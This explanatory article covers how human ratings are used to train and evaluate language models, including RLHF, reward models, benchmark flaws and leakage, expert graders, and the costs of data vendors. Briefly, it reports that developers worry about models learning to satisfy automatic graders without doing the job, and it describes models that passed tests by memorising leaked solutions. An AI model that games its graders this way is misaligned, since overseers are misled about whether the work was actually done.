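# Human ratings in AI training and evaluation: cost, validity and the raters' working conditions

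## What is a human rating, and where do AI developers use it?

A human rating is a person's recorded judgement of something an AI model has produced. The person may score the output, choose between two outputs, or mark one output against a list of criteria. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text in answer to a user's request, or prompt. Companies that build these models buy ratings from thousands of people and use them to train the models and to decide which of two models is better.

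In a typical task, a rater, who is paid to judge a model's answers, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Suppose a user has asked for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Answer A opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. Answer B opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which is pleasant but ignores the rule. Lambert (2026) prints both poems in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, to show when a developer can do without a rater. A few lines of code can check for the letter g, but no such check exists for whether the poem is any good, so developers pay people to answer questions of that sort.

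In a pairwise comparison, the form of rating that developers most often use for training, the rater chooses between two responses, A and B. In many versions, the rater also indicates how much better the chosen response is. A five-point scale lets the rater mark a tie, but an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one response. Developers commonly discard much of this detail by reducing the answer to "A" or "B" before they train on it.

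A rater can give a single score after seeing only one answer. Lambert gives a scale from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful), and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are a cruder version of such a scale. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points for each. For the goldfish poem, it might give five points for the letter g, three for the quality of the verse and two for brevity, so answer B could earn at most five of the ten points, however good its verse.

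Raters can also mark errors inside an answer. For example, they may label each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem as correct, neutral or incorrect. Each label applies to the step alone, so a sound step counts as correct even if the solution won't reach the right answer. This takes far longer than choosing between answers A and B, but it shows the developer where an answer went wrong, whereas the choice alone gives no reason.

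### Training a reward model

Nobody can write a formula for a good poem or a helpful explanation, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one much more easily than they can write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, relies on judging being easier than writing. Lambert describes RLHF in three steps.

1. The developer takes a model that has learned to continue text and trains it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests. Before this step even a strong model is hard to use. Lambert shows one completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006: it produces the name George W. Bush and then drifts into unrelated material, including plant breeders' rights.
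2. Raters compare answers to the same prompts, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters. It can score far more answers than any workforce could read, which makes the method attractive. The method's weakness is that the reward model also learns the raters' mistakes.

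OpenAI describes much the same sequence for ChatGPT and adds that its reward signals come from a variety of sources. Human ratings are one of several signals in current training. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass a test, developers can use the program instead of human ratings.

The reward model gives each answer a single number. To connect those numbers with raters' choices, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

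P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the reward model gives the first goldfish poem a score of 3 and the second a score of 2. The gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that a rater will choose the first poem 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

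The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. To train it, the developer computes the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose in each recorded comparison. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the first poem scores 1 higher than the second, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Training adjusts the reward model's internal settings to minimise the average penalty over all the comparisons.

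If 73 out of 100 raters choose the first poem, the average penalty is lowest when that poem's score is about 1 higher than the other's. If the raters split evenly, the average penalty is lowest when the scores are equal. The formula doesn't distinguish a real difference of taste from careless clicking, because either one pulls the two scores together.

The formula also assumes that each answer has one fixed strength, but real preferences may not fit that assumption. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If those preferences are equally strong, the formula's best fit is to give all three answers the same score. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only the better of the two on the screen. Both may be wrong, though the comparison can still be useful for training.

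Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write differently and make different mistakes. A developer therefore cannot buy one large set of ratings and rely on it for years.

### Comparing models and writing answer keys

Developers also use ratings to compare finished models. They send the same prompts to two models, ask raters to choose between the answers, and report the win rate, meaning the share of comparisons one model wins. The Bradley-Terry formula applies here too, with a score for each model instead of each answer. A model that wins 73% of its comparisons against another scores about one point higher. Some of these judgements come from members of the public instead of paid raters. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and can declare a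 tie, and OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they prefer.

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to write the tasks, decide what counts as a correct answer and check that the scoring works. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt plus a grader. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or an AI judge (a language model that rates outputs in place of a person) working from a rubric. If a model fails a task on every attempt, the task may be hard, or it may be impossible because its author made a mistake. To find out which, a second person can attempt the task without having seen the solution, which is called a "blind solve".

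An answer key can contain professional judgement that looks like plain fact in the benchmark's results. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) includes an example from a tax benchmark. Surge AI is a vendor, a company that recruits and manages people to produce data for AI developers. In the example, a client called Anna has moved out of her condo and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a large tax exemption, but it did not mention that she would lose the exemption if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. Surge AI faults the answer because a good adviser would have warned her, which is a professional's opinion about what good work includes.

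### Construct, validity and reliability

Researchers who study measurement call the quality that a measurement ought to capture the construct. For a bathroom scale, the construct is weight. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the measurement captures the construct and not something else. A scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are not valid as they stand. A scale that is right on average but varies by three kilos from one reading to the next is unreliable, and no single reading from it deserves much trust.

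The remedies differ too. Averaging twenty readings from the jumpy scale will give a figure close to the true weight, but averaging won't correct the other scale, and the result will still be two kilos too high.

Ratings can fail in both ways. Suppose the developer of the goldfish task wants to measure how well a model follows instructions, and a hundred raters all choose answer B because they like its verse. The ratings are highly reliable because the raters all agree, but they are invalid for that purpose because they reflect taste in poetry. The same ratings might be good evidence if the developer wanted to measure literary charm.

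Helpfulness and harmfulness, unlike weight, have no definition that everyone accepts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should therefore borrow methods from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring concepts like ideology and democracy. They separate defining a concept precisely from building the instrument that measures it, two jobs that developers tend to treat as one. In their example, a team that wants to measure text that demeans social groups first has to say which groups it has in mind and what counts as demeaning, perhaps by listing patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The team then chooses the raters, writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and asks the raters to count how often each pattern occurs.

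This separation makes faults easier to find. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, even careful raters will miss part of the construct, and the team has to fix the definition. If the list is complete but the guidelines are confusing, the team has to fix the instrument. In either case, the team has no true value to check the result against, which is why validity is much harder to establish for ratings of a chatbot's answers than for a bathroom scale's readings.

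### Developers, vendors and data workers

Most of this work involves three parties. The developer decides what to measure or train and typically contracts with a vendor, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. The vendor recruits and manages data workers, a term that covers everyone paid to label, write, check or moderate data for AI, including raters. The developer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor delivers the ratings in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract for comparisons as lasting about six weeks, with the early batches used largely to sort out misunderstandings. The workers often know very little about how their work will be used. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes people in Kenya who labelled data under project names like "Crab Generation" without knowing what they were training a system to do.

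Projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers to real users, checking for flattery among other things, while others review the raters' work. Only a minority of developers publish details of this process, and much of what the public knows about it comes from them, journalists and workers. Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose developers have released all their human comparisons together with the methods they used to collect them.

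Privacy International distinguishes generalists, who label everyday material in bulk and have long been the most common kind of data worker, from experts such as doctors and lawyers, who judge material in their own field. Developers now want many more experts. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms are recruiting specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

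According to Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the change came because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough for serious work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write one. Dzieza follows a writer, Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They spent hours on each task, inventing questions that a user might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made the answer ideal.

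Vendors have moved in the same direction. Barber and Denain found that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell simulated work tasks. Each task includes a copy of an application, such as a spreadsheet program or a booking website, a job to do in it, and a grader to score the result. Developers use most of these tasks for training and a smaller number as benchmarks. Instead of judging outputs one at a time, some experts now write down their standards once, and software applies them to every attempt a model makes. This gets much more use out of an expert's hour, but mistakes do more damage, because a badly written criterion distorts every score that depends on it rather than a single comparison. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about models that learn to satisfy the grader without doing the job.

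## Why do developers trust human judgement over benchmarks?

Developers say they pay human raters as well as running benchmarks because much of the work models now do has no single correct answer. Where an answer key does exist, it may have been in the model's training data. Benchmarks are cheap to run and set every model the same test, and developers still publish the results in their launch announcements. But they tend to turn to people when they want to know whether a model has become more useful to customers.

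### Open-ended work has no answer key

A program that scores an answer needs something to compare it with. For arithmetic, this is the correct number. For translations and summaries, researchers have long used a reference text written by a person and measured how much wording it shares with the model's version. The best-known such scores are BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE (for summaries).

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the historical standing of human evaluation to people's ability to notice whether a text is coherent, factual and appropriate, much of which word-matching scores miss. Suppose the reference is "The bridge closed because of ice". "Ice forced the crossing to shut" has the same meaning but shares only two of the six words, while "The bridge never closed because of ice" contains all six and means the opposite. People see the difference at once,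 but a score that counts shared words rates the second sentence higher. Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't help, because the second sentence matches four of the reference's five pairs and the first matches none.

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, showed how far human ratings and benchmark scores could differ. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and all had passed a screening test that covered, among other things, how well they recognised harmful content. They wrote example answers to prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers, and ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking produces comparisons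 quickly, since ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

OpenAI used this material to train its large language model GPT-3 by RLHF, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters then compared the two models on prompts from customers whose requests OpenAI had kept out of the training data. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions.

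Although raters preferred the model trained with RLHF, the first version of that training lowered its scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training, which made little difference to the raters' preferences. A developer who had looked only at those tests would have concluded that the new training made the model worse.

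In the same study, the researchers trained other copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. The researchers' explanation is that public collections favour tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

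This comparison somewhat favors InstructGPT, because OpenAI had trained the model on the preferences of the people who judged it. OpenAI therefore added a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is a useful check, though both groups came from the same vendors.

### The product is meant for people

Ouyang and colleagues made raters' preferences their main measure because a helpful answer has to fit what the user meant, which a prompt often leaves unclear. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also relied mainly on people when it published *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). Workers on contracting platforms held open-ended conversations with two models and picked the more helpful or more harmless response. Anthropic valued these tests because a conversation is closer to real use than a multiple-choice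 exam, and because the results let it rank its models.

Anthropic openly acknowledged the tests' drawbacks. They took a lot of time and money, and the workers who probed models for harmful answers risked having to read them. Results could vary with a worker's creativity, motivation and ability to spot faults. Even with the ratings, the company still had to decide how much unhelpfulness was acceptable, because a model can avoid harm by refusing every request.

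One of Anthropic's mistakes shows why it helps to have a person read the answers. BBQ, an automatic test of social bias, gives scores from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the company took this for progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked there, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They weren't, so the score was useless as a measure of fairness even though it had been calculated correctly. Anyone who had read a page of the output would probably have noticed.

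A rater is still only a stand-in for the user. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted, and they could not see how an answer would be used. Customers and their users may also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants a model to keep people on its site for as long as possible. People also sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them. Developers have good reason to consult people, since the product is for people, but they still have to decide which people to ask and what to ask them.

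### Benchmarks leak and wear out

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which includes popular benchmarks. Anthropic raised this problem in 2023 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and compared it to students seeing the questions before the test. It also found that trivial format changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. Some questions had wrong answers in the key or no answer at all. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, also found validity problems in commonly used fixed benchmarks, but added that case-by-case evaluation rarely works at scale.

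The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems is based on a real bug that programmers fixed in one of 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. It passes if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the collection in 2024 from a larger benchmark. Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 problems and removed the faulty ones.

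In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests checked fixes for three.

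The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a model had struggled with, so the share of flawed problems in the full set is probably lower. Even so, the 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so a model that was better at programming had little room to score higher.

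OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce parts of the problems or their original solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix word for word when prompted with only the task's identification number. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from a later release of the software. Leaked answers therefore make badly designed tests even less reliable, because a model that has memorised the original solution can pass a test that a model working only from the description would fail.

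On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI replaced it for now with another automatic benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of leakage. In future, OpenAI also wants to use tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, an approach it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

A benchmark can stop being useful even if none of its questions leak into training data, because scores near the maximum can't separate a good model from a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, describes three benchmarks as saturated in this way. One is ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the older weaknesses had appeared in training data, so it built a new version from weaknesses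 of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the old version and 5.5% on the new one. The new problems may be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Astra beat Sol on both versions, but its perfect score was a poor guide to how it would do on unfamiliar weaknesses.

### Professionals as judges

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, is the most developed attempt to replace an answer key with professional opinion. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that academic exams and coding contests had driven progress in reasoning but often fell short of the work that people do every day. GDPval, named after gross domestic product, takes its tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, estate agents and film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute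 most to US output.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that a professional made in response. The work takes an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each model attempted each of these tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model.

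Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first. Graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. They particularly liked its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of the time on slide presentations and 14% on plain text. Attractive slides may have swayed the graders, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations.

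The graders had to explain their choices, which helped the researchers learn what to fix in a way that a pass or fail alone would not have. The explanations showed that GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions. The researchers then wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to inspect its documents before submitting them. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

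Further experts also rated how bad GPT-5's losing entries were. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A win rate doesn't show how serious the failures were, because a dangerous error and a plainer layout each count as one loss.

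The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not edit the text, so a grader who knew the models could have guessed which was which. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

Human grading protects a test from faults in an answer key, but the tasks can still become too easy. Patwardhan and colleagues expected GDPval to last because a win rate has no natural ceiling. They reasoned that when models overtake the professionals, a stronger model can become the new opponent. Scores against the professionals have climbed fast. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) found that the top score, counting wins and ties, was 74% in February 2026. They thought the ceiling was unclear, since some of the professionals' work may leave little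 to improve. Two months later, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score in its table of professional tests.

Physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health, so they apply their judgement before any model answers. Adjusted for answer length, scores on the professional edition were 63.4% for Astra and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FrontierCode, by the coding company Cognition, tests whether the maintainer of a software project would merge a change (accept it into the shared code). Maintainers care about more than whether the code works. When OpenAI ran Astra on version 1.1, it told the model to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing tools and leave unrelated code alone. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set.

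Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with two other tests of paid work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as animating a set of earbuds, and experts judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best model scored 4% in February 2026. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and an AI judge checks each answer against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham consider that reasonable because the facts are fairly objective. An animation has no such list, so the Remote Labor Index needs people to judge it. In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published *GDPx*, a newer test that replaces GDPval's broad spread of occupations with fields such as chip design, biology and law, where they expect AI to earn the most. The best model scores 12%.

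### What benchmarks do better

Benchmarks are still useful when developers need results quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on September 3, the day the model launched. It placed Astra at 67 on an index of coding tests, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 and three points behind Fable 5.1, and reported that Astra cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5. No panel of professionals could have produced these results in a day. GDPval's method takes more than an hour per comparison, so evaluating a single model would take about 2,000 hours of expert time.

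Benchmarks are also easier to repeat. A laboratory can run the same 500 problems on last year's model and this year's, or test dozens of versions of a model during training, without worrying that the graders' standards have changed. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark and catch mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could trace the faults in SWE-bench Verified to specific lines in its tests, but nobody can inspect a rater's impression that way.

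Laboratories' benchmark scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same set-up. Anthropic complained in 2023 that some developers ran MMLU with techniques known to raise the score. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, using its own test software with two settings changed to resemble real use more closely. Under the benchmark's standard software, which treats all developers alike, Astra scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Both figures may be accurate, but only the lower one can be compared fairly with other companies' results from the standard software.

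### Human ratings as a "gold standard"

Researchers often call human ratings the gold standard, the measure against which they check all others. This is partly a convention. Unell and colleagues, who study how well AI judges reproduce human scores, define the human score as the "ground truth" in their mathematics. This is sensible for their problem, but it makes the raters right by definition. If the raters all overlooked the same error, an AI judge that also overlooked it would get full marks.

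The experiments support a narrower conclusion. InstructGPT's raters, working with prompts from real customers, detected an improvement that several benchmarks did not show. The study did not measure whether those customers got more done. GDPval has a similar gap because it measures graders' opinions of work such as spreadsheets and care plans, not what happened when somebody used it. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how the graders reach their decisions, including whether they think like a paying client or respond to surface appearance.

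The audit of SWE-bench Verified is stronger evidence for human judgement because it didn't depend on anyone's preferences. An engineer who said a test was unfair could point to the function name missing from the description, and any programmer could confirm it. But three engineers had checked each problem in 2024 and let those faults through. The later audit had at least six reviewers per problem, a second team to verify what they flagged, and a record of which problems a strong model kept failing.

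## What do ratings cost, and how long do they take?

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a developer about a dollar or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. An AI judge can supply one for less than a cent. Human ratings also take weeks to arrive, while an automated test usually finishes in minutes or hours. Raters can choose between two answers quickly, but much of the money and most of the time are spent on arranging the work.

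### The price of one rating

An older estimate shows how the arithmetic works. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used 2023 prices to work out the cost of comparing two summaries of a post on the website Reddit. The post and its two summaries came to 304 words on average. Google Cloud's rating service charged between $90 and $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words, so the midpoint was about $0.11 per unit:

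304 words × ($0.11 / 50 words) ≈ $0.67

The AI judge's cost was calculated from the price of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. Reading 830 tokens and writing a 61-token explanation cost just under $0.03. Because AI judges can favour an answer for its position, the judge assessed the pair again in the opposite order, bringing the total to about $0.06. The human rating cost more than ten times as much.

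Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge. They also budgeted for only one rater per comparison and no checking. To evaluate their own finished models, they had three people judge each item, and three ratings of the Reddit pair would have cost about $2. Their AI figure is based on GPT-4's price, but Google's PaLM 2 produced the ratings in their experiments.

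On Lambert's 2026 figures, a human rating costs at least a hundred times as much as an AI rating. The two estimates cover different tasks, so they can't be used to measure how much raters' prices have risen. Lambert says the gap is widening because human labour costs roughly the same from year to year, while models get cheaper for a given level of performance.

### What the developer is paying for

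Raters have to read everything they compare, so longer outputs cost more to compare. At Google Cloud's 2023 rate, comparing two 1,500-word reports would cost $6.60, about ten times as much as comparing the Reddit summaries.

Expertise can raise the price much further. In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls seeing a Scale AI price list with a low price for basic instructions and a very high one for a scientific report. Those prices were for written examples, but expertise makes ratings expensive too. If graders earn $100 an hour and a vendor keeps a third of what the developer pays, each of GDPval's hour-long comparisons would cost $150. All 1,980 comparisons would cost nearly $300,000 per model tested, though OpenAI may have paid more or less.

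Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of financial documents seen by The Information. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects it to reach 56% in 2030. At a 33% margin, a developer pays $1.49 for each dollar of direct cost, and at 56% it would pay $2.27. Mercor attributes part of the expected rise to changes in what it sells, so the markup on ratings may grow more slowly than these figures suggest.

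Developers also pay for ratings they never use. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of early batches than of later ones for poor quality. If a team discards a quarter of its $1 ratings, each one it keeps has cost $1.33. Having several people rate the same pair multiplies the cost again, and the number of raters needed depends on how much they agree.

Checking the work adds to the cost. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher they interviewed wondered how to make sure contractors weren't using language models to do the work. Part of the price vendors charge pays for people to catch this.

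When experts write tasks with automatic graders instead of rating answers one at a time, the developer pays them per task rather than per rating. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though very complex programming tasks can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. Exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as a task the seller can also offer to other laboratories. A $2,000 task can still be cheaper than $1 ratings. After a model has attempted it 2,000 times, the expert's work has cost $1 per score, and further attempts lower that figure, although the developer also pays to run the grader.

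Buying a cheap task can also cost more in the end. The startup Mechanize estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If the task's grader rewards the wrong behaviour, the developer loses most of that as well as the price of the task.

### What vendors earn and developers spend

Mercor's sales show how quickly demand has grown. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Two years earlier, gross revenue had been $10 million, according to Hornstein's *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. The research firm Sacra estimates that sales were running at $3 billion a year by the end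 of October 2026. Investors valued the company at $20 billion the following month, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to contractors. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that the company was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. This fits the other figures reasonably well, since sales were running at about $2 billion a year in June, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

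Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, attribute rising sales at Mercor and its competitor Handshake to AI developers' demand for lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who can grade models' answers.

These totals are too broad to show what developers spend on ratings alone, because vendors also sell written answers, simulated applications and other data. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for comparisons as a smaller one. It would buy 500,000 ratings at $1 each, or 50,000 at $10. In Interconnects, he put the cost of data for fine-tuning, the stage of training that includes RLHF, at more than $10 million.

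Some companies spend even more on tasks with automatic graders. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated environments for training. They found that contracts with the startups that build these environments were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of a website might cost $20,000, and a high-quality replica of a complicated product like the messaging app Slack might cost around $300,000.

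### Does human data cost more than computing?

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, estimates that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing for leading models in 2024. Zhu and Kang divided the total estimated revenue of data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the reported computing costs of leading models. These models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large.

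The two totals don't cover the same activity. Vendor revenue includes everything the vendors sold that year, even if it didn't go into one of those models. For example, Zhu and Kang don't name Google's Gemini among the models, but Interconnects describes Scale AI contractors working on Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Vendor revenue also leaves out raters whom developers employ directly, so the labelling total could be too high or too low.

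The computing total is much narrower because it covers only the final training runs that produced the released models, as Zhu and Kang say in a footnote. Developers also spend heavily on experiments, data generation and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that went to final runs at three companies. The last column below multiplies Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 by that share to show what the ratio would be if every developer divided its spending the same way.

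| Company | Final runs as a share of R&D computing | Labelling cost relative to all R&D computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 0.3 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 0.4 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 0.7 |

On any of these assumptions, labelling cost less than computing. The adjustment is rough, because the three companies are not the same set of developers and the shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Epoch AI started from stock market listing disclosures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, and relied on press reports for OpenAI's spending.

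OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, whereas Scale AI took in about $870 million from all its customers.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the labelling figure largely to Mercor. The figure is unlikely to describe total spending, because Mercor was still much smaller than Scale AI in 2024, and even very fast growth there would have added little to the total. It looks more like an average of companies' growth rates, which a single firm can raise sharply if it started from almost nothing.

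Zhu and Kang assume in both of their case studies that a human-labelled example costs $100. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing in its reinforcement learning. At the assumed price, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples and only $360 of computing. Its data would cost $60,000, or about 167 times as much as the computing.

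Zhu and Kang correctly point out that data would still cost more than computing in both cases if their price of $100 per example were ten times too high. But the real price could be lower than $10 or far higher than $100. MiniMax's data costs more than its computing only if an example costs over about $3.57, which is more than a simple preference at $1 but far less than an expert-written task at $200. The $14 million is what people would have charged to label the examples. MiniMax didn't publish its labelling costs, and developers can get examples from other models for much less. Even the full $14 million would be about a tenth of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D computing in the year to September 2025.

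The estimate is more convincing as a claim about the last stage of development. A company that already knows which training method works can skip many of the experiments, and it may well spend more on good human data than on the final training run. For a developer at the frontier, computing is still a much larger expense than human data. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. That is more than ten times Mercor's annual sales to all its customers, even at October's rate.

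### Why delivery takes weeks

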